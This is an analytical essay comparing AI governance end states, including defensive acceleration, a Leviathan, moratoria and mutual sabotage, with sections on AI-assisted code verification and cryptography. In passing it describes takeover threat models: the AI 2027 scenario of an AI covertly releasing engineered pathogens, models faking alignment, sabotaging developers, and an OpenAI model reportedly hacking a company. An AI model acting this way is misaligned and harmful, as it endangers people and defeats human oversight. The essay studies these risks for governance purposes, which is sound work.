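Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, introduced the term defensive acceleration in a 2023 essay, where he argued for supporting technologies that favour defence and discouraging those that favour attack. The idea draws on differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues took up in a 2022 paper. Even if people can't prevent a dangerous technology, they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Cheap tools for engineering viruses would do less harm if fast, adaptable vaccines came first. Sandbrink and colleagues would also promote safer substitutes for risky technologies.

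Katzke and Bullock consider defensive acceleration a secure end state if defence stays ahead indefinitely. It also keeps options open, because people would only postpone offensive technologies until the right defences were ready. They are less sure how to get there. Private companies lead AI development, and profit alone won't make them put defence first. For example, a company that cleaned the air in public buildings would earn little of the value the public gained from fewer infections. Katzke and Bullock therefore want governments to fund defensive research, reward companies that do it and ban offensive technologies. If the bans have to be international, they face the same coordination problem as a moratorium.

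Officials would also have to recognise a defensive technology in advance, which Katzke and Bullock admit is sometimes impossible. For example, a tool that finds software flaws helps people both repair and exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on AI defences may also speed up attacks, with sometimes unpredictable effects on the balance between offence and defence. It treats how to steer that balance as an open question.

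### The case that offence will dominate, and Buterin's reply

The LessWrong reader who preferred a Leviathan did not think defensive acceleration was viable. The reader claimed that a single powerful, uncontrolled model could launch an attack that killed most of humanity, even if many equally powerful models were defending against it. New defensive technology might change this, but the reader didn't expect any. The comment mentioned concerns about known technologies but gave no evidence. Biology is probably the best support for this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

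*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) makes the opposite case. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worst ending, an AI quietly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

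Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, early warnings that send infected people into quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut spread by a factor of 18. Buterin considers a factor of 10 to 20 enough to stop even measles, but the margin would be small, because someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing by 18 brings this to one or slightly less, but dividing by 10 leaves it above one, and the disease keeps spreading. Nearly everyone would also have to adopt all three measures.

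Buterin hopes that an AI already in a strong position would not risk an attack that might partly fail, but he does not promise that humans would win a biological war. Even deterrence requires that the AI can't hack every country's defences at once, doesn't control police and security forces everywhere, and can't talk people out of defending themselves. He also concedes that the biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones.

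The same reasoning leads Buterin to reject building a single dominant AI and making sure it is aligned. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it. Buterin thinks several actors need strong AI because defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, and a Leviathan depends on such a lead. This supports the LessWrong reader's claim that work towards one end state hinders the other, though Buterin and the reader disagree about which to abandon. Spreading powerful AI more widely would also give more potential attackers access to it.

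### Evidence from software

Buterin is most optimistic about cybersecurity, where he expects developers eventually to find every important bug before they release a program. The evidence is thin, since it rests partly on a trend line for bug rates that he took from an AI-generated survey. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives reasons on both sides. Defenders have to find and fix every critical flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice each of them. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%. An attacker with the same system could have used the flaws it found but did not patch.

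*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. A simple model shows why the effect of more investment can reverse. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses.

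| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

In this model, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. The defender must find nearly every flaw before the attacker is likely to find nothing, and the contest starts again with each new piece of software.

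Mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote them in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many libraries come with a small test program that feeds them random data to see if they crash. The project turned each test into a theorem that the program never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program checked it. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs.

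Lim and colleagues object that each proof covers only the way its test uses the library. They give the example of a made-up library that reads data in pieces, with a test that reads only once. The proof is correct, but it does not rule out a bug that appears when a program requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, which the library's rules allow. The second request reads 16 bytes past the end of the source.

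In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind went further in *AlphaProof Code* (2026). They used AI to prove that the unmodified code of Signal's encryption library has security properties such as forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals the keys. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

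But even correct code is insecure if it relies on a weak cipher. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods. The US government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

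This was partly a success for defence, because the companies warned the government and a replacement was ready. But two companies made such discoveries separately within months, and they point out that laboratories outside America are also working on AI. Organisations that switch slowly will stay exposed for longer. New cryptography can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported in July that researchers using Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, although this affected no system in use.

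Neither the proofs nor the cryptographic discoveries show that defence will lead indefinitely. The proofs cover only particular properties of particular programs, and the newly found weaknesses had existed all along, so a stronger model might find more. In August, an open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, covered in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), referred to a "defenders' window", which suggests a temporary advantage. Software is also unusually easy to defend, because developers can prove things about code and send out a repair overnight, neither of which is possible for the human body.

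Defence would have to be very reliable to meet the essay's standard of several hundred or thousand years. Suppose a technology that could cause a catastrophe appears once a decade. For an expected time to failure of 1,000 years, defences would have to be ready in time for 99 out of every 100 such technologies. If they were ready for 95, the expected time would be 200 years.

Katzke and Bullock suggest defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to a moratorium than on its own. Buterin also wants to slow the development of superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He notes that many of the hardware security technologies needed for defence would help inspectors verify the treaty. He sees military-related projects as the main source of risk and expects the people behind them to push hard for an exemption.

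## How have later researchers extended or challenged the comparison?

Katzke and Bullock ended their essay by asking for new theories of victory, thorough evaluations of particular theories, studies of which ones conflict, and a map of who in AI governance holds which. Researchers have since done some of each, mostly outside Convergence.

The essay had a modest reception. The copy that Convergence Analysis posted on the EA Forum has eight comments and a score of 84 from readers' votes. One comment is an automatic summary, and four are the exchange with the reader who thought theories of victory belong only in war. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports strong positive feedback from peers, but Convergence also used the review to seek funding. The essay later became optional reading in *Visions of Victory*, a unit of BlueDot Impact's AI governance course. Someone at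 BlueDot Impact wrote in working notes that a theory of victory was close to what they wanted from a strategy, though maybe less action-oriented.

Readers offered few new theories of victory. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI governance needs a theory of victory* suggested human extinction as a candidate, since some people welcome it because they see AI systems as humanity's "mind children". The commenter did not share this view, and a world without humans fails the definition of existential security. Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten calls a wish list and a road map, is a far more detailed proposal. Katzke and Futerman's case against racing to superintelligence is the best example of a close evaluation of a single strategy. It bears on the AI Leviathan because a developer has to win such a race to impose a Leviathan on everyone else.

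### Three strategies in nine situations

The essay's reception led Convergence to work with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures on a longer comparison. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) examined three strategies that roughly match the essay's end states.

Cooperative Development is close to defensive acceleration. National and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead, and those developers use aligned AI to build up the world's defences. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a small alliance nationalises or nearly nationalises its AI companies and races to a dominant position from which it can stop dangerous AI elsewhere. This resembles the first-mover route to an AI Leviathan, with more emphasis on keeping the project's overseers accountable. The third strategy, a Global Moratorium, is meant to allow time for research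 and new institutions before development resumes.

Martin and colleagues distinguish these strategies from theories of victory. A strategy sets out what to do in the near and medium term, whereas a theory of victory describes the end state and the broad path to it. A strategy can therefore succeed without bringing existential security. The original essay required a strategy to lead to its endgame. Dropping that requirement makes it easier to compare the options with current policy, but Martin and colleagues do not test whether any of them could keep the world safe for several hundred years.

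It instead ranks outcomes by a list of priorities. The first is to avoid extinction and any permanent future in which suffering outweighs flourishing. The second is to avoid a permanent but tolerable dictatorship, and the third is to avoid locking in even good values.

The choice of strategy then depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon TAI arrives, which here means AI that can fully replace a human remote worker. Alignment is "easy" if current training methods are enough, "moderate" if it takes methods that are still experimental, such as reading a model's internal states, and "hard" if it needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. Simplified to nine cases, the preferences are:

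| Alignment | TAI in under 5 years | TAI in 5–20 years | TAI in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if TAI is extremely close | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with strong institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

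Cooperative Development needs time because a whole society has to adopt a defence, while one person with a working weapon can attack. It also needs alignment to be easy enough for regulators to enforce. If alignment is nearly impossible, racing is pointless because it no longer matters who wins. A moratorium also becomes attractive when transformative AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easy, because the world would have no time to prepare for misuse or war.

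The three authors based these preferences on their own judgement, not on data or a formal model. They assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them, which they admit is unrealistic. Someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a war should still oppose it in the top left of the table, but less strongly than elsewhere. Martin and colleagues thought governments were most likely to adopt Cooperative Development and least likely to adopt a moratorium.

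If alignment is moderately hard and TAI is four years away, Cooperative Development would require regulators to tell aligned models from ones pretending to be aligned, at several competing companies, and would then leave little time to spread the defences. A single government project could put as much effort into alignment as it wanted and change course quickly, but it would be under pressure to cut corners, and if it failed there would be no other project to fall back on. A moratorium would remove the deadline, if governments could agree on one. Martin and colleagues don't choose between the government project and the moratorium. With 15 years, Cooperative Development becomes possible again, provided that institutions can react quickly to ambiguous warnings. If alignment is hard, they would choose a moratorium on either timeline.

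One reader objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misalignment is so much worse than delay. A defender of the analysis agreed that accounting for uncertainty would probably make the case for a moratorium stronger than the table shows, but argued that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst result, because careful developers would lose the lead they needed to build defences.

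Some invented numbers illustrate how these two points interact. Suppose that if alignment is hard, anyone who builds TAI causes a catastrophe. If it isn't, Strategic Advantage ends well 80% of the time, and a failed moratorium ends well 50% of the time. A moratorium that holds always ends well. Let *h* be the chance that alignment is hard and *m* the chance that a moratorium holds. Strategic Advantage then ends well with probability 0.8(1 − *h*), and attempting a moratorium ends well with probability *m* + 0.5(1 − *m*)(1 − *h*). If *m* is 30%, the moratorium is better once *h* exceeds 33%. If *m* is 10%, *h* has to exceed 71%. The reader's conclusion therefore depends on a moratorium having a decent chance of holding.

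### Which choices close off others?

Katzke and Bullock asked which theories of victory conflict. Martin and colleagues answer the related question of how easily governments could move from one strategy to another.

Cooperative Development leaves governments the most room to change strategy. They could tighten its rules step by step until they amounted to a moratorium, or turn to Strategic Advantage if cooperation failed. Strategic Advantage is much harder to leave, because a country that has been racing has given its rivals little reason to trust it. A moratorium could give way to Cooperative Development, and a proposal called *A Narrow Path* plans for something like this after a 20-year halt. But if chips kept improving during the halt, AI could advance abruptly as soon as it ended. Martin and colleagues think a move from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage is probably infeasible.

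They suggest that governments unsure of their situation should start with Cooperative Development where circumstances allow. But their table rules out that strategy when TAI is less than five years away, so a government that relied on it might have to switch just as time was running out. A government could also end up with Strategic Advantage without choosing it, if all the leading companies were in one country and international coordination failed. An attempted moratorium that mostly held back careful developers would weaken both alternatives, since both rely on those developers being ahead.

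### Two independent maps

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reached a much firmer conclusion. Writing for MIRI, they set out about 400 research questions under four scenarios, and named the analysis by Martin and colleagues as one of the two earlier works most like theirs. In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop AI development, then use them until researchers are justifiably confident that it is safe to continue. In the US National Project, the American government races for control of AI worldwide. Light-Touch is similar to the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

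| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They consider only the first scenario, a halt, acceptable, although they call it difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". The halt might have to last for decades.

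These ratings are also judgements, and they follow largely from Barnett and Scher's premise: they expect superhuman AI in the 2020s or 2030s and regard loss of control as the default result. Martin and colleagues also prefer a moratorium if alignment is hard and time is short, so the two analyses disagree mainly about how likely that situation is. They also compare different alternatives. Barnett and Scher's nearest equivalent to Cooperative Development is Light-Touch, which has much weaker regulation and no comparable international effort, so its poor ratings are weak evidence about how a well-run version of Cooperative Development would perform.

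The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for common ground among strategies instead of choosing the best one. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine "strategic visions" that differ in how involved governments are, how centralised AI development is, and how states deal with one another. They rate each vision on its feasibility and on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and a small group using AI to seize power. They also identify the factual questions behind the disagreements, such as how fast AI will improve and how much it will change the balance of power between states.

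They then ask which policies would help under most of the visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies does well under almost all of them, while a larger American lead over China has less value in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Comparing policies this way is close to what Katzke and Bullock wanted, since it lets people with different goals see where they can work together.

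But counting how many visions a policy serves can mislead if most of those visions would fail. On Barnett and Scher's ratings, a policy that served three of their four scenarios might serve only the dangerous ones. Even the case for cybersecurity has an exception. Very good security would undermine Threat of Sabotage, which requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them.

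### A balance among several powers

Threat of Sabotage is also relevant to an end state that Katzke and Bullock left out, a balance among a few powers. One EA Forum reader proposed this end state, and another expected continued racing to upset the balance. Mutual sabotage is meant to stop that race. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had described a similar arrangement, which they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by analogy with mutually assured destruction.

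Training an advanced model currently takes many thousands of chips, which makes a project fairly easy to find and disrupt. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, and that sabotage could lead to war. They are interested in the arrangement mostly as a step towards an agreement with proper verification.

Like nuclear deterrence, mutual sabotage would work only if leaders act rationally. In a footnote, Katzke and Bullock suggest that states with transformative AI (TAI) might be rational enough for deterrence to work. But mutual sabotage is supposed to keep states from getting TAI, so it couldn't rely on that rationality.

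A balance between states that already had TAI would depend on how quickly the technology spread. Martin and colleagues argue that if followers can always catch up, ordinary deterrence might prevent war even without strong treaties. If AI improves much faster than it spreads, the leader can pull away. If a rival is six months behind and AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. A balance that is stable at the slower rate may collapse at the faster one, so the reader who doubted it was right about a rapid takeoff but not necessarily about a slow one.

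### The plan people were already following

Katzke and Bullock also wanted a map of people's unstated theories of victory. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, reconstructs one. That theory relied on conditional safety commitments, which the writer had helped to propose.

As the writer recalls, the plan in mid-2024 began with buying time. Companies would promise to stop scaling their models if tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and governments would set limits that developers must not cross. A less popular way to gain time was to help a responsible company get many months ahead. Researchers would then use AI that was powerful, but not too powerful, to speed up safety research perhaps two or three times. Finally, they would turn that research into technical and political solutions for superintelligence. People put the least work into this last step, and many hoped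 to "wing it". One commenter thought this was the plan of a particular group, not of the whole field.

By Katzke and Bullock's criteria, it was a fairly specific strategy without an endgame. It set out which organisations to join and which research to do, but did not describe the secure world that would result. This supports their complaint that the field lacked explicit goals, though people still acted on the plan without a defined end state.

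Much of the original plan went badly. Other companies' commitments were looser than Anthropic's, many did not mention withdrawing a dangerous model, and Anthropic later weakened its own. The more ambitious technical research had not succeeded, and the US government openly opposed AI safety as a cause. AI also progressed quickly enough that the writer could no longer rule out nearly full automation of programming by 2028. In Martin and colleagues' table, shorter timelines count against Cooperative Development, the strategy most like the original plan.

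*Have we already lost?* still answers its title's question with no. According to its third post, improvised methods for aligning and controlling models had worked longer than some people expected, and the American public remained sceptical of AI. The writer also saw no attempts by models to sabotage their developers' work. This assessment dates from April, before Kokotajlo described the OpenAI model that hacked another company.

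Another reason for hope was that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, which made a plan based on Anthropic's lead more plausible. The writer estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the talent in AI safety, weighted by skill, though a commenter objected that there are many other safety organisations. If the estimate is right, the less popular way of buying time has become the main one. Many people in the field have moved closer to a private version of Strategic Advantage without publicly debating whether they want the end state it leads to.

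### Keeping options open without choosing an end state

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take the opposing view that governments should not choose an end state yet. They advise democratic governments to avoid overregulating AI for now and to build up their ability to regulate it later. Winter is the director of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, is not the Justin Bullock of the 2024 essay.

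Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. They therefore argue that governments should hire experts, secure access to information about AI systems, and give regulators flexible powers. They think these measures would cost companies almost nothing, and that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on them.

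They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure "a thousand times over". For that to be true, the benefit would have to be 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a slight improvement in how governments handle TAI might not be. The general case for spending heavily doesn't need such an extreme figure.

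In practice, this overlaps with Katzke and Bullock's recommendations. Until one theory of victory is clearly best, they too favour actions that serve several theories, including strengthening governance organisations. Winter and Bullock also accept that preparation may no longer be enough if TAI is close and serious dangers appear.

The two papers differ over which options to protect. Winter and Bullock say their approach makes sense for people who want a government-run project to build TAI, as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, and for those who prefer Buterin's defensive acceleration. Both futures include TAI. Winter and Bullock call a treaty banning frontier AI a bad idea with no realistic chance in the near future, although they ask supporters of a ban to back their policies in the meantime. They expect new technologies to do more good than harm in the long run,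 as most have in the past. But Katzke and Bullock are concerned with a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and past technologies are weak evidence about that risk.

Letting AI advance while governments prepare also removes the option of a moratorium, which has to begin before anyone builds the systems it would forbid. To keep that option, governments would need something like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, with chip tracking and agreed inspections in place before anyone decides to use them. The Off Switch would not stop any development by itself, so it fits the idea of keeping options open. But it would demand more of chipmakers and data centres than the negligible burden Winter and Bullock promise.
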